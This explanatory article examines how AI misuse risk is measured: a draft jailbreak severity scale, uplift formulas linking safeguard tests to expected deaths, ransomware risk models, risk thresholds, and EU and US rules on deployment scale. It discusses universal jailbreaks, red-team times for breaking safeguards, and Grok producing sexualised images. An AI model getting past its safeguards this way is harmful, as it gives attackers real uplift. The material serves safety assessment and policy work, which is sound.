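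### A scale for jailbreaks

In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
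|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work for? | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
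| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. A jailbreak could be very useful to an expert hacker but require expertise in manipulating language models as well. Capability gain is lower if the model gives many wrong answers along with the right ones, because the attacker then needs expertise to tell them apart.

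The evaluator adds the four scores to get a level. Because the levels are roughly exponential, adding points is a little like multiplying risks. If each point meant three times the danger, two extra points would mean nine times. But Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit", so the points are rough judgements.

Jailbreaks that give attackers no capability gain are an exception, and stay at CJS-0 even if they are public and easy to use. For other jailbreaks, the evaluator can raise the calculated level but not lower it. The evaluator may raise it, for example, if the jailbreak will take a long time to fix or becomes worse when combined with others.

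According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), Anthropic's example of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack. Its example of CJS-0 is a standard database attack example from common tutorials.

A jailbreak's severity rating depends on the baseline, which is what other tools can already do. Anthropic's examples include Log4Shell, a critical flaw in Log4j, free software that many programs use to record their activity. In two of them, a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool can, so the jailbreak is severe. In a third, a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, when every scanner can detect it, so the capability gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0.

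Amazon's jailbreak would get a very different rating on the scale depending on whose account was right. On Anthropic's evidence, it added no capability and would be rated CJS-0, however easy it was. On the officials' account, it added a great deal of capability, and the ease that Moussouris noticed would raise the rating further. A shared scale would have made the disagreement clearer, but someone would still have had to test what the technique could do.

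The exception for jailbreaks with no capability gain is convenient for Anthropic, since it would clear the company in the case that led to the scale. The rule is still sensible, because a government gains little by recalling a model that reveals only what any scanner can find.

Over several releases, though, the moving baseline can hide a growing total risk, just as the post-AI baseline can. A jailbreak rated CJS-3 in June could be rated CJS-0 by December without being fixed, because open-weight models have caught up.

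### What the scale leaves out

None of the scale's four axes measures how many people use a model, so the same jailbreak gets the same score on a model with 100,000 users as on one with a billion. This is partly reasonable, because the scale rates a technique and a determined attacker can usually open an account on either service.

Discoverability accounts for part of the difference, because it affects how far a technique can spread. But it measures how easily one attacker can obtain the technique, not how many attackers there are. A jailbreak posted on a public forum gets the top score even if almost nobody has heard of the model it works on. The same post about ChatGPT would reach many more people who already have an account.

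A secret jailbreak is also likely to stay secret for less time on a larger service, because more people may stumble on it. If 10 million users would rediscover a technique about once every ten months, a billion similar users would do so about ten times a month. An evaluator who gave the secret technique a discoverability score of zero on both services would miss that the score could become outdated much sooner on the larger one.

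Anthropic's draft allows the evaluator to raise the rating if a jailbroken model finds a new critical flaw in widely used software. That reflects the number of potential victims, which may have little to do with how many people use the model. The draft's list of reasons for a higher rating is not exhaustive, so an evaluator could also consider the model's user numbers, but the draft does not require it.

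Resilient Cyber argues that the scale should also consider what a jailbroken model can access and do. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's live systems. The article bases this criticism on experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A CVSS base score does not show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether a particular organisation is exposed to it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has replaced repair rules based on CVSS scores with a broader decision framework.

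The article's writer is a founding member of a competing project, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, and recommends adding the new scale to it. But the criticism is sound, and it matters more as companies give agents access to more systems. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations won't do the extra work of adjusting a general score to their own circumstances, just as most didn't with CVSS.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but worry that companies grade jailbreaks of their own models. A serious jailbreak damages a company's reputation, so companies have a reason to understate how serious it is. The rule against lowering a calculated level doesn't help if the company has already set the four scores too low. The two researchers want companies to publish their grading rules and allow appeals to independent experts, and eventually want an outside organisation to receive and grade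 reports.

A company also cannot rate a jailbreak if reports of it never reach the right people. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Anthropic's new programme for Fable 5 is more open, because anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a secrecy agreement, but like the scale, it covers only cyberattacks.

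In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system of its own, modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A common system would make it easier to compare jailbreaks of different companies' models, though the Forum's members include those companies. None of the three factors measures how many people use the model.

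## How can deployment scale be put into a risk estimate?

An estimate of how much harm a model will do in a year has to allow for how many attackers use the model and how quickly jailbreaks spread. A severity scale for jailbreaks can leave out the number of users because it grades a technique. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes one way to estimate yearly harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The one in this paper includes an "uplift model", a set of formulas that turn the results of safeguard tests into expected harm per year.

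### The terms of the uplift model

The model covers novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. Organised groups and trained scientists, who may account for more of the danger, would need a separate estimate.

The expected harm in a year is:

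R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

- a is the expected number of attempts in a year.
- D is the expected damage from each success, for example in deaths or dollars.
- f(t) describes how much time attackers will spend before they give up or finish.
- p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds.

The integral is the average success rate across all attempts, so R is the number of attempts times that rate times the damage. The company calculates R for a world without its model, one with an unprotected version and one with the protected version it plans to release, using a different success curve for each. Uplift is the expected harm with the protected version minus the expected harm without the model.

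Experts on the threat estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the time attackers will spend and the success curve for attackers without AI. Tests of the model's dangerous abilities help them estimate the curve for attackers using the model without safeguards.

The paper's formula for the risk without AI contains a misprint. It uses the success curve of the unprotected model, but by the paper's definitions, it should use the curve for attackers who have no assistant. The difference is large, as the example below shows.

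### Safeguards as lost time

Clymer and colleagues treat a safeguard as something that wastes an attacker's time. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days with an unprotected model. With the protected model, the attacker also spends a time E(r) getting past the safeguards. The success curves are then related by:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Suppose an attacker needs 200 answers and can use five a day, so the work takes 40 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 80 days, the attacker has the same chance of success after 120 days with the protected model as after 40 days with the unprotected one, though some attackers will have given up before day 120.

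To measure E(r), the company pays a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long it takes. When the company would have banned a tester, it tells them so and adds a time penalty based on a separate test of how hard it is to open a new account. Actual bans would slow the work and make the results more erratic.

A universal jailbreak changes the shape of E(r). An attacker who relies on narrow jailbreaks loses more time with each new request, but the time lost stops growing once the attacker has found a universal one. If someone else has already published it, the attacker loses almost no time.

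This way of counting makes some test results look less impressive. In 2025, a testing team needed seven hours to break one model's safeguards, which is only 1 or 2 percent of a three-month full-time project. A novice would probably need far longer than these experts did, and bans would add to the delay. But a one-day delay does little to stop someone who is willing to work for three months.

The formula also goes wrong when safeguards are very strong. It assumes that attackers keep using the model however much time they lose, so it can give them a lower chance of success than they would have had without AI. A real attacker would give up on the model and go back to books and search engines, so the protected curve should never fall below the curve without AI.

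### A worked example

Suppose novices make 20 attempts a year at an attack that would kill 10,000 people. Half of the attempts last a month, 40 percent last three months and 10 percent last a year. Novices lose two days to the safeguards for every day of useful work, so they get as much done in three months with the protected model as in one month with the unprotected one.

| Time spent | Share of attempts | Success without AI | Success with unprotected model | Success with protected model |
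|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 0.02% | 0% |
| 3 months | 40% | 0.005% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 12 months | 10% | 0.08% | 0.5% | 0.12% |
| Average | | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

All of these numbers are invented. Multiplying each average by 20 attempts and 10,000 deaths gives the expected harm:

| Situation | Expected deaths per year | Uplift | Average time between successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
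| No AI | 20 | | 500 years |
| Unprotected model | 200 | 180 | 50 years |
| Protected model | 40 | 20 | 250 years |

The safeguards prevent 160 of the 180 deaths that the unprotected model would add. The misprinted formula would give the protected model an uplift of 40 − 200 = −160, which would wrongly imply that releasing it saves 160 lives a year.

In this example, the attackers who spend a year make a tenth of the attempts but account for 60 percent of the risk from the protected model. The safeguards stop the impatient attackers completely, but the patient ones still have a better chance of succeeding than they would without AI. Estimating how long attackers will persist can therefore matter as much as estimating how many there are.

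### Where the number of users enters

The model has no variable for the number of users. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts per year, so another 100 million people asking for recipes would not change the result. That is reasonable for ordinary users, but wider use can still affect the estimate in several ways.

Wider deployment can raise the share of attackers who have access to the model. The example assumed that all 20 attempts involve the model. If only half do, the protected model's uplift is 10 deaths a year. The uplift rises to 19 when 95 percent of attackers have access, and further growth in users can add at most one more death a year.

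Wider use can also lengthen the time that a public universal jailbreak is available, since more people may find and share one, as Clymer and colleagues also warn. Suppose that everyone learns of a public jailbreak at once and that it makes the protected model as dangerous as the unprotected one until the company fixes it. If a jailbreak of this kind is open for a share s of the year, the expected uplift is:

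20 × (1 − s) + 180 × s = 20 + 160s

Raising s from 2 percent to 20 percent increases the expected uplift from about 23 deaths a year to 52, even though the number of attackers, their skill and the model's abilities stay the same.

A jailbreak that stays open for a week is available for about 2 percent of the year, and ten that don't overlap are available for about 19 percent. So if a growing number of users found ten public jailbreaks a year instead of one, the uplift would roughly double. If the company fixed each jailbreak in a day, it would cancel nearly all of that increase and bring the uplift back to about 24.

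| Share of attackers with access | Uplift, jailbreak open 2% of the year | Uplift, jailbreak open 20% of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 26 |
| 95% | 22 | 49 |
| 100% | 23 | 52 |

A model that moves from the top left of this table to the middle of the right-hand column becomes about four times as dangerous, though it might have gained a hundred times as many users. The estimated risk depends on the number of users but need not grow in proportion to it.

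The assumption of a fixed number of attempts may also be wrong, because a capable assistant might encourage more people to try. If the protected model doubled the attempts to 40 a year, the expected deaths would be 80. Without the model there would still be 20 attempts and 20 expected deaths, so the uplift would rise from 20 to 60. The formula would give 40, because it uses the same number of attempts with and without the model.

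### How quickly a company has to respond

The calculation above assumes that the risk jumps to its highest level on the day someone publishes a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues ran a simulation in which the risk climbs gradually. Attackers start at random times. When a universal jailbreak appears, those already at work keep their progress and continue at the faster rate of someone with an unprotected model, while new attackers start from nothing. With the example settings, the risk took three months to pass the company's limit.

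The company in the example promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month of noticing the problem, so it has about two of the three months to notice it. It can then improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model. The researchers chose the one-month period arbitrarily, and their settings are illustrative, so the three months are not a forecast for any real model.

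An extreme case shows how much the delay can matter. Suppose an attack needs 90 days of unrestricted help, and nobody has made any progress before the jailbreak appears. If the jailbreak stays open for 120 days, only attackers who start in the first 30 days can get the full 90 days of help.

| Days the jailbreak stays open | Added deaths if the danger jumps at once | Added deaths if an attack needs 90 days of help |
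|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 30 | 13 | 0 |
| 73 (20% of the year) | 32 | 0 |
| 120 | 53 | 13 |

The true figure for a slow attack is probably between those in the two columns, because some attackers will be partway through when the jailbreak appears. A company that fixes jailbreaks in a week or two can tolerate quite a few of them when the attacks are slow. The number of users then matters much less than whether the company notices and fixes each jailbreak.

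This reassuring result depends on the model's assumption that attackers can use only a fixed number of answers a day and gain nothing from asking for more. But an attacker who expects the company to fix a jailbreak has a good reason to ask all their questions in one night and save the answers. An agent could help work out what to ask. Saved answers would be less useful for problems that come up later, such as a failed experiment, but a jailbreak that worked for only one day could still lead to some harm months after it was fixed.

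The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak does not encourage more attempts. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a company probably couldn't update its safeguards in time during a short attack, and they leave that problem open. Even the example company's daily classifier updates would come too late to stop break-ins as fast as some of those with ARTEX.

Restricting access is the last resort, and it becomes harder to justify as more people depend on a model. A company that counts on being able to switch its model off should therefore check whether it would still be willing to after another year of growth.

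### Estimates for cyberattacks

Novice attempts at mass killing are so rare that experts have to guess most of the inputs to a risk estimate, but cybercrime leaves more records. Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Most of the central team work at SaferAI, the nonprofit that later tested GLM-5.2.

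Each of the nine risk models multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage each success causes. The researchers first estimated these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They then estimated how each would change if AI could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general procedure. The final step is to draw many random values from the experts' ranges and use them to calculate a range for the total.

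The paper gives the full inputs for one type of attack without AI. In this attack, gangs of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom.

| Input | Low estimate | Most likely | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom per success | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
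| Recovery cost per success | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The low and high estimates are meant to be the 5th and 95th percentiles. A gang has to complete nine uncertain steps to succeed, and multiplying the most likely probabilities for those steps gives a success rate of 6.4 percent. The most likely values imply 2,000 attempts, 128 successes and about $104 million of damage a year.

That total is very uncertain. If everything else is unchanged, it falls to about $4 million with the low estimates for gangs and attempts and rises to about $1 billion with the high ones. Both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but the range shows how little anyone knows about the number of attacks, even for a common crime.

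Murray and colleagues derived their figure of ten gangs from a rough estimate of 700 groups and individuals who carry out ransomware attacks. They assumed that 200 of these were gangs of the right kind, that 40 percent of those gangs attack companies of this size, that 40 percent of the remainder both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of what is left break in by this route. Published figures for the share that both steal and encrypt data disagreed widely. If the true share were 80 percent, the estimate would double.

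The estimates of how much AI helps are even less certain. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part estimated AI's effect on only this type of attack. For the other eight types, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different kinds of expert. On the type that both the humans and Claude assessed, Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times Claude's.

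The human experts also disagreed with one another most about quantities. This makes the effect of scale harder to measure, because scale affects risk mainly through the number of attackers and attempts.

In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two, it appeared to reduce it, which the researchers attribute partly to how Claude handled uncertainty. No single factor explained most of the increase across the models. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Claude's reasons for this included the risk of getting caught and a lack of infrastructure.

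The attacks of autumn 2026 cast doubt on that last result. The estimate of 200 attempts a year depended heavily on working hours, because the researchers assumed that the average attempt takes a gang about five person-days. An agent that carries out most of a break-in removes much of that limit. If each gang could supervise 2,000 attempts a year with the same success rate, the expected damage would rise from $104 million to about $1 billion, even with no more criminals.

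Murray and colleagues warn readers not to use their numbers for decisions yet. In their risk models, they leave out new defences and assume that every attacker has full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. They justify assuming full access by noting that even leading AI models were still easy to jailbreak, and they suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve.

Both safeguards and deployment scale would naturally enter the estimate through a factor for the share of gangs that can get unrestricted AI. This factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds, because gangs without AI still attack. Suppose unrestricted AI would triple ransomware damage from $104 million to $312 million, and 30 percent of gangs can get it. The expected damage is then $104 million plus 30 percent of $208 million, or about $166 million. For experienced criminals, who can already open an account or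 buy one, the share depends more on the strength of the safeguards than on how many other people use the model.

### Thresholds for added risk

A risk estimate helps a company decide what to do only if the company has also decided how much risk is too much. Most companies' safety policies set limits on what a model can do rather than on risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that scores on tests of dangerous abilities are inputs to a risk estimate and cannot replace one. The same score can correspond to very different risks, depending on who has access to the model and how well its safeguards work.

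*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how other industries set limits on risk. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For each plant, British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

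The unit of such a limit determines whether it accounts for scale. If airlines double their flying hours, the aviation limit allows twice as many failures a year. A limit on the share of an AI model's answers that are harmful would likewise permit more harm as use grew. A limit on the total added harm per year would stay the same as use grew, so the more a model's spread increased its danger, the better its safeguards would have to be.

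Suppose that, in the example of the 20 attackers, a regulator allows a model to add at most 25 expected deaths a year. If every attacker has access, a universal jailbreak can be open for at most 3.1 percent of the year, or about 11 days. If only half of them have access, the limit is about 68 days. A company could use these numbers to decide how many people it needs to find and fix jailbreaks, and how many more it will need if its model becomes popular. The limits are probably stricter than necessary for slow attacks, because the danger takes time to build up.

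Koessler and colleagues recommend that when AI adds to an existing danger, the threshold usually refer to the added risk and state it in absolute terms. They point out that a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks. A percentage limit would treat the two alike, even though a 5 percent increase adds 500 deaths a year to a danger that kills 10,000 people annually and half a death to one that kills ten.

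A percentage limit also allows more added risk as the existing risk grows. If a company may raise the existing risk by 10 percent, it can add two expected deaths a year when the existing risk is 20 deaths a year. Once other models have raised that risk to 200, the company can add 20. An absolute limit avoids this problem, although many small additions can still add up to a large one. Koessler and colleagues note that whoever sets a threshold has to define the baseline.

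A risk estimate also depends on the period and place it covers. One suggested period for AI companies is 12 months, although the estimate would then leave out a weapon that takes several years to develop. Because people use the main models all over the world, the limit may have to cover harm anywhere.

### Are the numbers just guesses?

The estimate depends on inputs that nobody knows. If there are two attempts a year instead of 20, and a success kills 1,000 people instead of 10,000, the protected model adds 0.2 expected deaths a year instead of 20. Experience won't reveal the right inputs soon, because even with the unprotected model in the example, there is an 82 percent chance of ten years without a successful attack.

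A precise number can also mislead people, and a company has a reason to choose assumptions that make its risk look low. By assuming five attempts a year instead of 20, it could cut its estimated uplift by three-quarters without making its model any safer. Koessler and colleagues regard unreliable estimates as the main argument against risk thresholds. They recommend using these thresholds to inform decisions about releasing a model but not to determine them. For now, they think companies should rely mainly on thresholds for what their models can do.

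Clymer and colleagues call their method a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think that an uncertain risk model is generally more useful than none. A company that releases a language model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it writes down an estimate. Writing one down lets other people see what the decision depends on. Murray and colleagues similarly argue for publishing their inputs, because an expert who thinks there are 40 ransomware gangs instead of ten can say so and recalculate the total.

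Some conclusions also hold even if some of the inputs are wrong. In the uplift model, the number of attempts and the damage per success scale every result equally, so the safeguards in the example prevent eight-ninths of the added deaths whether there are two attempts a year or 200. The uplift model can therefore compare two sets of safeguards, or show the value of faster repairs, even if nobody knows how many attackers there are. It is much less reliable for deciding whether a language model's risk is below an absolute limit, because the unknown numbers matter most there.

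Another response is to estimate risk in broad ranges. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors place the likelihood and severity of a harm in broad bands, such as factors of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. If they estimate that the protected model adds between 10 and 100 expected deaths a year, it clearly fails a limit of one and clearly passes a limit of 1,000, but they can't tell whether it meets a limit of 25.

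A company in that position could assume the worst case within the band, but Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious estimates may "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly. Learning more about the input that matters most would often be better. For a slow attack, that might be how long novices persist, while for ransomware it might be how many attacks one gang can supervise.

Outsiders can make the estimates harder to manipulate. Koessler and colleagues suggest using external assessors and asking different people about separate steps of an attack, so that nobody can easily adjust an answer to get the total they want. Touzet and colleagues describe a system in which developers model the risks, independent experts check the work and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

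Estimating the share of attackers who have access to a model requires information from both companies and governments. Companies know how many people use their models and how often the safeguards block those users, while governments know more about how many people are planning attacks and what those people can do.

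## Do laws and company policies count deployment scale?

Most rules for advanced AI models apply when a developer trains a model with enough computing power, or when the model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. The main exception is the EU's Digital Services Act, which imposes extra duties on online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Other European rules consider user numbers but don't set a number of users at which safeguards must improve.

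| Rule | What triggers the strictest duties | Role of user numbers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 calculations in training, or a decision by the European Commission | The Commission considers them in its decision |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million average monthly users in the EU | They are the trigger, if the service is a platform or search engine |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 calculations in training and yearly revenue over $500 million | None |
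| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | None |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary testing of leading models | None made public |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks | Dangerous capabilities | No threshold |

### The EU's AI Act

Companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" have extra duties under the AI Act, including testing the models, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model is in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model that it judges to have equivalent capabilities or impact.

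The compute threshold doesn't depend on use, so a model stays in the same category whether it has 1,000 users or a billion. But when the Commission decides whether to designate a model, it considers seven criteria listed in Annex XIII of the Act, and the last two are the model's reach in the EU market and its number of registered end users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, but it sets no number for end users.

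A leading company could easily reach the threshold of 10,000 business users. OpenAI has 2.5 million business customers worldwide, so it would reach the threshold if one in 250 were in the EU and counted as a registered user of the model. But that would satisfy only one of the seven criteria, and the Commission would still have to decide whether to designate the model.

The AI Act is unclear about whether a model could be classed as posing systemic risk through reach alone. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, from the explanatory text that precedes the law's articles, treats reach as an alternative to high capabilities. But the legal definition of systemic risk, reprinted in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. On a strict reading, a chatbot without such capabilities would not qualify,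 even if it had 200 million users.

The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice also see capability as the core of the definition. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They warn that the compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and suggest exploring thresholds based on other factors, including capability.

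The compute threshold has a practical advantage because a company knows before releasing a model how much computing power it used, but learns the number of users only afterwards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats compute partly as a sign of future reach. The sign is rough, because a model trained with a lot of compute can fail to attract users, while one trained with much less may reach hundreds of millions of people if it comes with every new phone.

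### What the Code of Practice requires

The Code is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it have to consider whether a risk grows with a model's reach. The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes the number of business users and the number of end users, which counts people who use the model through another company's product.

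The same list includes the number, abilities and motives of people who might misuse the model. For a catastrophic attack, these factors matter much more than the total number of users. The Code also recognises that a few people can cause disproportionate harm, so a company can't dismiss a risk just because only a tiny share of its users are dangerous.

Growth in use also matters after release, because companies have to update their reports to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, if a change in how people use a model seriously undermines the case that its risks are acceptable. They also have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months, but can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" have not changed. The Code does not make clear whether having more users counts as a change in affordances, so a company whose model had only become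 more popular might be able to skip the update.

Under the Code, whether a risk is acceptable depends mainly on the model's capabilities. Companies must sort most risks into tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", and they may add estimates of risk. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but a verbal rating such as "moderate" is enough.

Suppose a company's highest tier covers models that can help a novice make a known weapon. A model in that tier stays there when its user base grows from 10 million to a billion. The company has to strengthen the safeguards only if it finds that the risk is no longer acceptable.

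The Code requires safeguards to withstand jailbreaking well enough for how the company distributes the model. A public chatbot may therefore need stronger safeguards than a version for a few vetted partners, but the Code doesn't specify how much stronger.

### The 45 million threshold

The Digital Services Act sets its user threshold at about a tenth of the EU's population. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes this as a first for an AI chatbot. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. It will have to assess and reduce risks that include illegal content, harm to minors and to users' mental well-being, and threats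 to public security.

PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI must also undergo independent yearly audits and assess new features before release if they are likely to critically affect these risks. Vetted researchers will be able to request data, which could help answer some questions about ordinary users that OpenAI's own figures leave open, such as how often ChatGPT responds badly to people in a crisis.

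To come under these duties, ChatGPT had to count as a search engine as well as pass 45 million users. In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, well over twice the threshold. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) describes the remaining legal question of whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. By the time the Commission decided that it was, the average had reached 159.1 million.

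Even that figure covers only people who use ChatGPT to search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that most people use ChatGPT in other ways, and that it is unsettled whether the new duties cover the chat function. They suggest that the chat function might count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. If it does not, a jailbroken conversation about weapons might fall outside the law unless ChatGPT searched the web.

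The Commission could act on Grok sooner because X was already designated as a very large platform. It opened an investigation into Grok on 26 January 2026, four weeks after X released the feature that people used to undress women in photographs. Grok needed no new designation, and because the threshold is based on the number of users, nobody had to show that Grok was among the most capable models.

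But enforcement can take far longer than the 11 days in which Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images. The Commission fined the shopping platform Temu almost exactly two years after designating it. If a case against ChatGPT took as long, a fine would come in late summer 2028.

User numbers can also affect who supervises an AI system in the EU. Amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says they make the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines. The AI Office also supervises any system whose provider made the underlying model, so it would supervise ChatGPT even if few people used it. The platform rule matters more when a large social network adds a chatbot based on another company's model.

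### The American rules

California's SB 53 applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest duties fall on those with a yearly revenue of more than $500 million, who must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

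Revenue partly reflects use, since companies with more customers usually earn more. But a company that gives away an open-weight model could have 200 million users and little revenue, and a large retailer could exceed the revenue limit even if only its own staff use its model.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes most harm to ordinary users. The risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a chatbot's bad advice contributed to 1,000 deaths in separate incidents, they would not meet this definition.

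New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses similar thresholds. The main difference is the deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and generally 15 days in California. Neither state shortens the deadline for more widely used models, although a public jailbreak can do more damage in 15 days if more people are ready to use it.

A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order rules out a licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, argues that one now exists in practice. The government had used export controls to force the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

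Both interventions concerned models with strong hacking abilities, which suggests that officials care more about capability and public access than about the number of users. This is uncertain because in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

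### What the companies promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind require stronger safeguards when a model's dangerous capabilities pass a threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity because of what the model can do, and the rating would be the same if only 1,000 people used it. None of the three companies requires stronger safeguards as use grows or at a set number of users, though their frameworks have clauses that could let them loosen safeguards because of a competitor's behaviour.

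In practice, the companies consider who has access. Anthropic puts much stricter safeguards on Fable 5, which is public, than on Mythos 5, the same model restricted to vetted partners. But this distinction doesn't help a company decide what to do when a public model goes from 100 million users to a billion.

A company would need to know how much risk it is willing to accept to make that decision. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria and found that every company scored below 25 percent on defining this. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. If a company hasn't defined "acceptable", nobody can calculate how many more users would make the risk unacceptable.

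Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could raise their scores considerably without new research. But Stelling and colleagues based their criteria on an earlier proposal by some of SaferAI's own staff. They also graded written commitments rather than what companies do, so the scores may miss careful risk estimation that a company does without promising to.

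The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) later reached a similar conclusion. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June. Anthropic's safety framework received a B−, OpenAI's a C+ and Google DeepMind's a C. The report recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that the other two make theirs measurable. It also found that all three, along with Meta, had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached their limits. The institute campaigns for stricter AI safety, but its complaint about missing numbers is easy to check.

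Companies also need a list of the ways people might misuse a model before they can estimate how wider use affects each one. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report that most organisations don't list these systematically, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

### The case for duties that rise with use

The strongest reason to link duties to user numbers is that harm to ordinary users, such as people in a mental health crisis, grows roughly in line with use. Tests of a model's capabilities don't measure how many such people it reaches. A duty to check how well a model treats vulnerable people should therefore become stricter as more people use the model, even if it is far from the most capable.

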